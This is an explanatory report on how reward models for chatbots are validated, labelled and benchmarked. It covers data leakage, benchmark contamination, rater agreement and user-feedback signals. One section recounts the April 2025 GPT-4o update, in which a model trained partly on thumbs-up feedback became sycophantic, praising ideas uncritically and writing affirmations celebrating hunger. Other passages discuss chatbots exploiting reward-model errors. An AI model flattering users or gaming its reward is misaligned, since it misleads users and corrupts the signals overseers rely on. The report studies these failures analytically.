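An example used to train a scorer can no longer be used to measure how well it works. Navarrete-Parra, Uc-Cetina and Reyes-Magaña (2023) illustrate the problem in *Aligning a medium-size GPT model in English to a small closed domain*. They built a small Spanish chatbot to answer questions about a degree programme at their university and fine-tuned it on 90 questions with correct answers. They then sampled five new answers to each question and had a person rate these from 0 to 1. They trained the scorer on the 450 rated answers plus the 90 original ones, which they scored 1.0, for a total of 540 examples. The validation set consisted of the same 90 originals.

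This validation set was flawed because all its examples were also training examples and all of them were correct. A scorer that gave 1.0 to every answer would have had a perfect validation result. The team meant the set only to check that the scorer rewarded correct answers, and they concede that it is hard to tell whether wrong answers got low scores.

Wrong answers were common enough to matter. When the scorer chose among ten candidates, about 44% of the chatbot's replies matched the dataset or were otherwise appropriate. Another 32% invented facts or misread the question, and most of the rest were gibberish. Human evaluators preferred these replies to those chosen without the scorer, so the scorer probably learned something useful, but its validation result isn't evidence of that. Holding out 18 of the 90 questions, each with its original answer and five rated ones, would have given 108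 validation examples, with both good and bad answers.

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a question set does not guarantee that it memorises the set. The same figures show that after two epochs of fine-tuning on the team's small question set, the chatbot still produced plenty of errors for a scorer to learn from.

Adding the validation split to the training data gains little when the dataset is large. HelpSteer2's validation split is 5% of the data, so including it would add about 1,000 rated replies to about 20,000. Including it can also do more harm than good, because other people use these splits as tests. Huo and colleagues built their benchmark, MRMBench, from the original validation splits of HelpSteer and a safety dataset because developers typically exclude validation sets from training. Training a scorer on those splits makes its result on the benchmark meaningless. Since the original validation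 splits serve as test data in MRMBench, Huo and colleagues set aside another 1,000 examples for each task as validation data for choosing a learning rate.

The one good reason to train a scorer on validation data is to give it more data once the developer has chosen the learning rate, the number of epochs and the other settings. The developer keeps those settings and retrains on the training and validation data together, which will probably make the scorer slightly better. But the developer then needs a separate test set to measure it, and has no validation data left to check whether the retraining went wrong.

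### How much choosing a checkpoint inflates the result

Using validation data only to choose a checkpoint leaves the scorer's parameters alone, but it still biases the validation result. Suppose a scorer ranks 70% of preference pairs correctly in the long run, and the validation set has 500 independent pairs. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.020, or about 2 points

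With a standard error of 2.05 percentage points, a scorer with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score 68% or 72%. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70%, whose validation errors are independent. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 1.87 × 2.05 = 3.8 points too high, and the developer will report an accuracy of nearly 74%.

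The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs:

| Equally good checkpoints | Apparent gain with 500 pairs | Apparent gain with 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

Checkpoints from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between their validation errors is ρ, the apparent gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the gain falls from 3.8 points to 1.7. Runs with different data or different starting models have less correlated errors, so choosing among them inflates the result more.

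Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score is still reasonable. It tends to find a better checkpoint when they differ and does no harm when they are equally good. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point. The checkpoint with the highest validation score will then appear about 4.3 points more accurate than the average checkpoint, but will actually be about 0.8 points more accurate. The developer should keep that checkpoint but not use its validation score as an estimate of its accuracy.

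The same bias arises when a team uses a public benchmark to make its choices. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter scorer with eight losses and compared the results on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, followed by a version with a temperature setting at 93.7 and one that emphasises difficult pairs at 93.6. These gaps are much smaller than the benchmark's sampling error of roughly half a point, so they are weak evidence of which of the three losses is best. The paper in effect used RewardBench as a validation set, but it also reports the winner's 93.8 as its test result.

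After releasing their scorers, the team filtered the training data further and restored some examples they had discarded. The 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose to 96.8. They did not release this version yet, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. That was sensible, since another RewardBench result could not have shown which it was.

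### When training data overlap with a benchmark

Training data can also overlap with a test by accident. The Skywork scorers learned from about 80,000 preference pairs. Some came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset for which Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, wrote both the users' requests and the replies. RewardBench's maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of these requests might overlap with the benchmark's prompts. They suspected that the Llama model had trained on those prompts and was reproducing them.

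Liu and colleagues searched for shared sequences of at least seven words, removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both scorers on the remaining 77,000 or so. If the overlap had been inflating the results, they should have fallen. The averages rose instead:

| Scorer | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original data | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
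| 8 billion, overlap removed | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27 billion parameters, original data | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27 billion, overlap removed | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflict with RewardBench's. This is possible because the pairs overlapped with RewardBench in their prompts, not their labels. Another reward model had chosen the preferred replies in Magpie Ultra, possibly for qualities that RewardBench penalises. Liu and colleagues did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm the conflict.

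The rises of 0.5 and 0.6 points could also be due to sampling error, which is about that large. Another possible cause is early stopping, for which the retrained scorers used a small validation set. This could account for part of the difference if the originals ran for a fixed two epochs, as the paper's description of the training suggests.

The removal cut the number of overlapping training prompts found by the same search from 5,402 to 445. Removing the remaining 445 made practically no difference to the scores. This is decent evidence that shared prompts did not inflate these results, but it does not show that overlap is harmless in general, because a scorer trained on the benchmark's own replies and labels could memorise the answers.

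The problem extended beyond Skywork. A widely used collection of 700,000 preference pairs had 15,349 prompts that overlapped with 800 prompts in RewardBench. Several high-ranking scorers on the benchmark's leaderboard had been trained on affected data, so even comparisons between scorers may have been unfair.

### How to keep a fair test

The simplest precaution is to split the data by prompt, so that all the replies to a prompt go into the same set. Suppose raters compare four replies to each prompt, which gives six pairs, and a developer moves a random 10% of all pairs into the validation set. The chance that none of the other five pairs for a validation pair's prompt is in the training set is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Almost every validation pair would therefore share its prompt with a training pair, and usually a reply as well. The scorer could then do well on the validation set by remembering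 which replies won in the training data.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* uses separate data for each stage. The chatbots' supervised fine-tuning used its own demonstrations. For each of two datasets, the scorers were trained on ten replies to each of about 42,000 prompts and tested on about 2,300 other prompts. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did much the same for a scorer that judges programs written to solve optimisation problems. They used 2,700 problems for training and 300 for validation, chose a score threshold from five candidates using the validation set, and checked that the training problems did not appear in their test benchmarks. The same method applies directly to scoring chatbot replies.

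Conversations need more care when split into training and validation sets because their turns overlap. The prompt for a chatbot's third reply contains its first two replies, so if the third is a training example and the second is a validation example, the scorer has already trained on the validation reply. All the turns of a conversation should therefore go in the same set. This matters even more when every reply carries the score of its whole conversation, as in MILABOT's data, because a random split by reply would put the same user's score in both sets. Near-duplicate prompts should also go in the same set. A search for shared word sequences finds copied prompts but can miss paraphrases.

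Holding prompts out leaves less data for fine-tuning the chatbot and training the scorer, which is a problem for small projects. Cross-fitting, a method from statistics, avoids much of this loss. A developer divides the prompts into five parts and fine-tunes five chatbots, each on a different four of the parts. Each chatbot then answers the prompts in the part it did not train on. The scorer can train on replies to every prompt, each from a chatbot that could not have memorised the reference for that prompt. The developer can also fine-tune the final chatbot on all the prompts.

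QA-Feedback already had reference answers for all 3,853 training questions. Cross-fitting would have given the scorers 35% more questions, but it would have taken about 100 more hours of labelling and five rounds of fine-tuning instead of one. The replies would also have come from five slightly different chatbots, each trained on a fifth less data than the final one, so their errors might have differed slightly from its errors.

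The same method, cross-fitting, can score every labelled reply with a scorer that hasn't trained on it. The developer trains five scorers, each on four-fifths of the labelled prompts, and uses each to score the remaining fifth. The scores are therefore suitable for setting a threshold or the weights in a combined reward. They can also be used to estimate accuracy. With 2,500 pairs, the estimate uses all of them and has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, compared with 2 points for a single validation set of 500. But if the developer compares 20 designs this way and keeps the best, its estimated accuracy is still too high.

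Only a final test set, labelled in the same way as the other data and not used in these choices, can correct that. If a scorer is right about 70% of the time, measuring its accuracy with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 2,100 independent pairs. If the developer changes the scorer because the test result is disappointing, the test set has become a validation set, and the next version needs a new test set.

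However, testing a chatbot on new prompts is not an independent check if the replies are scored by the same reward model that was used to train it. Sun and colleagues evaluated their chatbots on 2,000 prompts from each dataset's validation or test set, but they scored the replies with the reward model they had used in training. This can show whether the higher scores carry over to new prompts, but not whether the replies are better, because any mistake in the reward model that a chatbot has learned to exploit will raise its score on the new prompts too.

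## How do the choice and quality of labels change the score?

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets and tested the resulting scorers on RewardBench. The datasets were HelpSteer2; its predecessor, HelpSteer; Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations; and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

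| Training data | Size | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 rated replies | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | Over 160,000 messages | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | Over 37,000 rated replies | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

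The smallest dataset produced the best scorer, so dataset size cannot explain the ranking. Random guessing would score 50, so the HelpSteer scorer had learned very little about safety or reasoning. Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's chatbot version of the same model, scored 76.0 without any of this training, higher than the scorers trained on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer.

Label quality was only one of the differences between the datasets. HelpSteer's prompts were all business tasks, such as summarising a supplied document, and averaged about 2,500 characters. A single model wrote every reply. HelpSteer2 took most of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and its replies came from several models and some human writers. A scorer trained only on summaries and extracted facts may do badly on a safety question even if its raters were careful. The team also chose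 the weights for combining the scorer's five outputs by searching for the best result on RewardBench, and it used the same training settings for all four datasets after tuning the learning rate. These choices may have favoured HelpSteer2 by a few points, but they probably do not explain its 20-point lead over the others on harder chat, where the scorer has to tell a very good reply from a good one.

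A newer comparison gives a much smaller spread. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four preference datasets. The scorer trained on all 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3 reached 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. HelpSteer2-Preference, less than a quarter of the size, gave 77.3% and 68.6%. Skywork's much larger collection, which mixes human and model labels, gave 73.6% and 64.9%. Training on only part of HelpSteer3 could work better than training on all of it. The multilingual part alone gave the paper's best Bradley–Terry result on RM-Bench, 82.4%, and the English parts alone gave the best on JudgeBench, 73.7%.

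The number of comparisons can also overstate how much information a dataset contains. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that shuffling these comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because the comparisons for a prompt reuse the same few replies. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy.

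### How HelpSteer2 raised agreement

HelpSteer2's first ratings were poor, with kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, at 0.472 for correctness and 0.169 for coherence. Wang and colleagues had decided to use at least three raters for each reply, where HelpSteer had used one, and they added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each rater scored both replies to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to score them consistently. The team and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, had at least two people review each annotation, and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. When a reply had five ratings, they kept the three that agreed most.

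These changes raised kappa to 0.715 for correctness and 0.387 for coherence. The team then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, which raised kappa to 0.793 and 0.428. Over the whole project, they discarded about half of all annotations.

Clearer guidelines can help people judge better, but discarding ratings raises kappa even if nobody judges better. Suppose five raters score a reply's helpfulness as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, covering the whole scale. The three ratings kept because they agree most could be 1, 2 and 3. These differ by at most two points, so the reply stays in the dataset. The mean squared difference between raters, which kappa depends on, has fallen from 5 to 2. The published figures don't show how much of the increase in kappa came from this effect and how much from better judgment, except in the last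 step, which only discarded data.

The procedure can also discard the only accurate rating. Suppose a reply wrongly gives Jupiter's orbital period as 30 years. Two of the first three raters give it a 4 without checking, while the third looks it up and gives it a 1. Two more raters join and also give it a 4 without checking. The three ratings that agree most are then all 4s, so the scorer learns to give the false reply a high score.

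*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why raters disagree. The researchers released HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those for samples that the original team had dropped. Raters disagreed about which of two replies was better in 24% of pairs, leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read a sample of the pairs with disagreement and recorded the reasons, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 44% of the sampled pairs, formatting in 32%, factual or other errors in 24%, an unclear prompt in 22% and taste in 22%.

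Most of what the filter removes is therefore disagreement about style, which a correctness scorer doesn't need. The quarter that involves errors is more valuable because it includes mistakes that some raters noticed and others missed. Sending those replies to a person with time and sources to check them would be better than dropping them. The filter is also badly matched to separate criteria because it goes by differences in helpfulness. It can remove a reply because raters disliked its length, even if they all agreed that it was correct.

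Filtering also leaves few examples of disagreement in a scorer's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression scorer on averaged or majority labels and measured the gap between its scores for the two replies in a pair. The gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 1.34 where some raters strongly preferred one reply and some strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained with such a scorer would get nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers. Scorers trained on every rater's label to predict a distribution instead of a single number were better at identifying disputed pairs.

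Another remedy is to ask raters a different question. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) had them estimate how many people out of ten would share a preference, so a rater could prefer one reply while recording that most people would choose the other.

### Where labels come from

Paying several people to rate every reply is expensive, so developers have tried other sources of labels, each with its own kind of error.

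| Source | Advantage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist raters | They can check technical claims | Rewarding whatever the guidelines emphasise, including style |
| Users' thumbs and reactions | Plentiful, and from the people the chatbot serves | Rewarding agreement or engagement |
| Artificial bad replies | Almost free | Examples that are too easy, or not actually bad |
| Other AI models | Cheap and fast | Passing on the labelling model's own preferences |

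HelpSteer3 is the best documented public example of specialist labelling. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for scientific and mathematical questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models. The team wanted specialists because people now use chatbots for longer and harder tasks, including code, which HelpSteer2 had left out.

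The scorer trained only on the code comparisons was poor at recognising correct code. It got 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, hardly better than guessing, while the scorer trained only on science and mathematics got 66.7%. This is probably because the guidelines asked raters to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program worked. Their ratings may have been sensible for real software, but they did not measure correctness alone. On RM-Bench, the code scorer was right 94.0% of the time when the correct reply was longer or more elaborately formatted than the wrong one, and 52.2% of the time when the wrong reply was.

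OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training labels, and asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The training labels therefore give a scorer no basis for rewarding truth when it conflicts with helpfulness.

The choice of raters may also affect length bias. HelpSteer3's English scorer preferred a short correct reply to a short wrong one in 84.6% of cases, but only 59.8% when the wrong reply was longer. For the multilingual scorer, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different contractors supplied the two groups of raters, and the English group gave strong verdicts more often. The prompts also differed, so the raters are only one possible cause.

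### Users' reactions as labels

Chatbot users can give feedback without being asked, such as by stopping their replies, writing at length or sounding pleased. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) tested such signals on public data from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online. The data contained 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users.

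Researchers labelled each chatbot message good or bad according to what the user did next. One version counted a message as good if the user replied at all, and another if the reply had at least 20 words. Others required a reply of at least five words that an existing classifier rated as positive or joyful. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the chatbot's message. To test each version, they had BlenderBot generate 20 candidate messages and kept the one with the highest score.

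The table compares the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. Crowd workers judged these comparisons, and a language model judged the other qualities.

| What counted as a good message | Lead | Off-topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
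| User replied | −1.0 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply | +6.5 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply | +9.5 | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for long replies gave the largest lead, followed by selecting for joyful ones, and both leads were statistically significant. Selecting for any reply at all produced the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because a provoked user is likely to answer. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If each percentage comes from 200 messages, as the half-point steps suggest, the rise in unfriendly messages from 9.0% to 12.5% is about one standard error, while the fall in controversial messages from 17.0% to 8.5% is more than two and a half standard errors.

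Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many messages or words the user would write in the rest of the conversation, but could not train an effective scorer. MILABOT likewise learned little from scores for whole conversations. The user's next message is a more precise label because it follows directly from the reply being judged.

These signals, though, are weak measures of relevance, coherence and correctness. None of the versions clearly reduced off-topic messages, and a few may have increased them, perhaps because a slightly irrelevant question keeps people talking. A long or happy reply from the user also doesn't show that the chatbot's statement was true, since a user may well react happily to a pleasing falsehood.

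### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This kind of label caused problems on a much larger scale at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of quality. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea and support for delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

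*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, changes to how the chatbot used its memory of users, and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

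Changing the weights of the two scorers can make a flattering reply outscore a frank one, even if the primary scorer stays the same. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary scorer gives the frank reply one point more than the flattering one, and the thumbs scorer gives the flattering reply two points more. If the primary scorer has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs scorer has a weight of 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training pushes the chatbot towards flattery on every prompt where the two scorers differ in this way.

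OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but the ones used for release decisions did not measure sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare the results, users seemed to like it. But these tests relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared a bias with the new reward. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would do well on them.

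The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. A few days later it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and in some cases invite volunteers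 to try a model first.

This is strong evidence that a worse chatbot can still get good results from users, but weaker evidence about the thumbs reward's role. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without that reward. Memory may also have contributed, since the company had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Artificial bad replies

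Developers can also make negative examples without human judgements. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used conversations between people, giving each real reply a reward of +1 and randomly chosen replies a negative reward. *WeaSuLπ* (Khandelwal, 2021) corrupted conversations differently for each criterion. To train a relevance classifier, it split a conversation in two and either replaced one part with a piece of another conversation or shuffled the order within a part. To train a coherence classifier, it either replaced one of the chatbot's turns with a random utterance or shuffled the pairs of words in that turn.

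These artificial labels depend on definitions as much as human ones do. Khandelwal labels a clear but random reply as incoherent, while HelpSteer2's raters would have given it full marks for coherence and none for correctness. Some of the labels are also wrong, because a random reply such as "That sounds great" can suit many conversations. Khandelwal warns that training on noisy artificial labels often brings little or no improvement, and he trained in stages to limit the effect of the noise.

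The more serious weakness is that random replies are too easy to reject. A scorer can reject a reply about cooking to a question about Jupiter just by checking whether the two share a subject. The reply about Jupiter's moons would pass the same check, and a modern chatbot is more likely to produce that kind of irrelevant reply. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues reported that their reward correlated strongly with human judgements of conversations, but their chatbots did worse on dialogues unlike those in their training data.

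Artificial examples are most useful for faults that are rare in real data. HelpSteer2, for example, has few incoherent replies, so adding a few thousand shuffled ones could teach a scorer to recognise broken text. Teaching correctness requires subtler changes. RM-Bench introduced small errors into good replies from one strong model, then had people verify that the original was right and the altered version wrong. The same procedure could produce training pairs that differ almost only in correctness, though people would still have to check them.

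### Labels from other models

A developer can ask a strong language model to compare or rate replies instead of paying people to do it. GPT-4 labelled two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues argue that the labelling model's accuracy limits the quality of the data, and they report that GPT-4 is 86.0% accurate on RewardBench. They add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to imitate it, and that OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of its labels.

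A scorer can surpass the model that labelled its data, because random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. In the HelpSteer2 results, an 8-billion-parameter scorer called ArmoRM, trained with GPT-4 data, reached 90.8 on RewardBench. It beat both GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter scorer trained on HelpSteer2, which reached 88.8 overall but did better than ArmoRM on harder chat, by 80.3 to 76.8. Consistent mistakes in the labels do not cancel out, so if GPT-4 always favours a certain layout, the scorer will learn to favour it too.

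Bias in the scores becomes harder to detect when related models write the training data and judge the results. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a chatbot can pick up a model's preferences from the synthetic text it trains on and then score higher when that model is the judge. The effect may be larger when the model has a distinctive style or format, because the chatbot has more to copy.

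Human and model labels can also be combined. HelpSteer3's raters wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues tested whether these comments help a model judge if another model's critique is sound. On the researchers' 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49.0% when judging them directly. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those in the human comment, their accuracy rose to 91.8% and 85.7%. The sample is small, but the gain for the weaker model is too large to be chance. A short written reason therefore seems worth collecting even if the developer plans to train an ordinary scorer, because it makes later checks by a cheap model much more reliable.

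### Why the labelled replies should resemble the current chatbot's

A scorer learns which features separate good replies from bad ones in its training data, and those features can change as the chatbot improves. Suppose an early chatbot often stops before answering the question. Its longer replies are better on average, so the scorer learns to reward length. A later version always answers, and its longest replies have the most padding. The scorer now gives the worse reply the higher score, even though the old labels were accurate.

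The four-dataset comparison is consistent with this. All four scorers did well on RewardBench's ordinary chat, which pairs a good reply with a bad one. Only the scorer trained on HelpSteer2, whose replies came mostly from newer models, also did well on harder chat. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed, but training on labels for weak replies did not prepare a scorer to choose between strong ones.

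The usual solution is to keep collecting labels. In InstructGPT's procedure, OpenAI could collect new comparisons of replies from the best current policy, train a new scorer on them, and then train a new policy. Wang and colleagues, who worked with written feedback, used a regression model to predict the reward of a critique. The model became less accurate as training changed how the judge wrote, so they updated it throughout the judge's training, using the critiques for which they had human comments. This came close to the results of having human comments for all the data.

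The earlier turns in a conversation also have to be realistic. For legal reasons, HelpSteer2 replaced ChatGPT's turns in the ShareGPT conversations with replies from an in-house model. This model could see the user's later messages, so it could write replies that led up to them. HelpSteer2 reports that most of the resulting conversations were coherent, but some contained contradictions or unhelpful replies. Raters could still judge the last reply in its context. A scorer that has to judge whether a reply is consistent with earlier turns would learn more from real conversations between people and the chatbot.

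### Predicting raters who supplied no training labels

A scorer might learn the habits of a few dozen raters instead of what people in general prefer. OpenAI tested this by dividing InstructGPT's labellers into five groups and training scorers on four groups at a time. The scorers predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The gap is small, so the scorers had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared.

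Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a scorer can predict a labeller's choices better than another labeller does, so the maximum accuracy may be well above 69.6%. Suppose every labeller has the same chance, p, of making the more popular choice on any pair. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a p of about 0.84. A scorer that always picked the more popular reply would match a labeller's choice about 84% of the time. This estimate is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but it suggests that differences between people did not cause all of the scorers' errors.

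The test covers a narrow range of raters. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors with a screening test, gave them the same instructions and let them ask questions in a shared chat room, and this included the group left out each time. OpenAI also hired separate labellers who had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the original labellers did. The chatbot's improvement was therefore not specific to the first group, but the new labellers came from the same vendors, and neither test measures how well the scorer predicts users' preferences. HelpSteer2's raters were all in the United States, so it is similarly uncertain how well its scorers predict the preferences of users elsewhere.

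Raters who agree about the replies can also use the scale differently. One may give most replies a 4, while another reserves 4 for exceptional ones. *PEBS* (2026) argues that pooling such ratings fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. It proposes estimating each rater's use of the scale and pulling the estimates towards the group's, so that a rater with few labels does not get an extreme correction. The method did not help in every case. For coherence scores from three Llama-type models, two results were negative and the third was inconclusive.

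A correction for each rater also assumes that the person's way of rating stays the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's labels shift as their state changes during the work. If working conditions affect everyone in the same way, averaging several raters' labels will not remove the error, and high agreement will hide it. Developers can check for shifts by having raters rate some of the same replies early and late in a session and comparing the ratings.

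## How can one tell whether a scorer will train a better chatbot?

The direct way is to train a chatbot with the scorer and have people judge the result, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers start with a cheaper test. They collect pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, and count how often the scorer puts them in the right order:

accuracy = (pairs in which r(x, better reply) > r(x, worse reply)) / (all pairs)

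Guessing which of two replies is better gives 50% accuracy. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the highest possible accuracy on some older preference test sets at 60–70%, because raters disagreed about so many of the pairs. A scorer that gets 68% on such a set may have almost no room to improve. Accuracy also ignores the gap between two scores, so a scorer that rates the better reply 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that rates it 10 higher.

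### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from pairs with a definite reason for the preference, such as a bug in a program or a false statement. They took many of the prompts and replies from existing tests of chatbots. The best scorer at the time, ArmoRM, reached 89.0. (Its average is 90.8 without the older preference sets, which the original formula counted at half weight.)

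Within months, the leading scorers were scoring in the mid-90s, and the benchmark could barely distinguish them. Many of its pairs were easy. One group paired replies from GPT-4 Turbo with replies from a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model, and another paired replies rated 10 with replies rated 1. The benchmark also reused prompts, which made contamination more likely.

A scorer with a high RewardBench score could also have a serious bias. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork scorer reached 94.3 after its developers removed the overlapping training data. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong reply has the more elaborate style, the same scorer was right only 42.1% of the time, according to a table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

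Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made three main changes in *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and they checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common chatbot tests. In most domains the scorer has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also added new domains. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the highest-ranked scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, except for ties, which are scored with a separate formula.

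| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad replies | Top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answers | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request the chatbot should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
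| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 81.2 |

Scorers typically do about 20 points worse than on the original. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a scorer to rank a good reply above three bad ones. If a scorer ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it will do this only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the three comparisons share the same good reply, so their errors tend to coincide.

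The focus domain is the closest to relevance, and the factuality domain is the closest to correctness, but no domain tests coherence. In one focus example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad replies discuss its effects on the environment or on later diplomacy. In a factuality example, a mostly sensible comparison of two forms of cricket includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus". The top scorer's 98.4% on focus is impressive, but replies that answer a different question are fairly obviously irrelevant. It is harder to judge the relevance of background information that a user may or may not want.

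The top scorer in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table averaged 84.1. RM-Bench leaves less room for improvement, since a version of the same scorer trained on 40 million preference pairs has reached 96.0 there. RewardBench 2 results are comparable only if they use the same format. *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9 for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model used as a judge, but apparently on pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

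The first version of the benchmark is still informative about scorers that nobody has tuned to it. Across 17 scorers that Malik and colleagues trained, results on the two versions correlated at 0.97. The correlation was weaker for other developers' scorers, possibly because some of them had been optimising for the first version.

### Testing correctness and coherence separately

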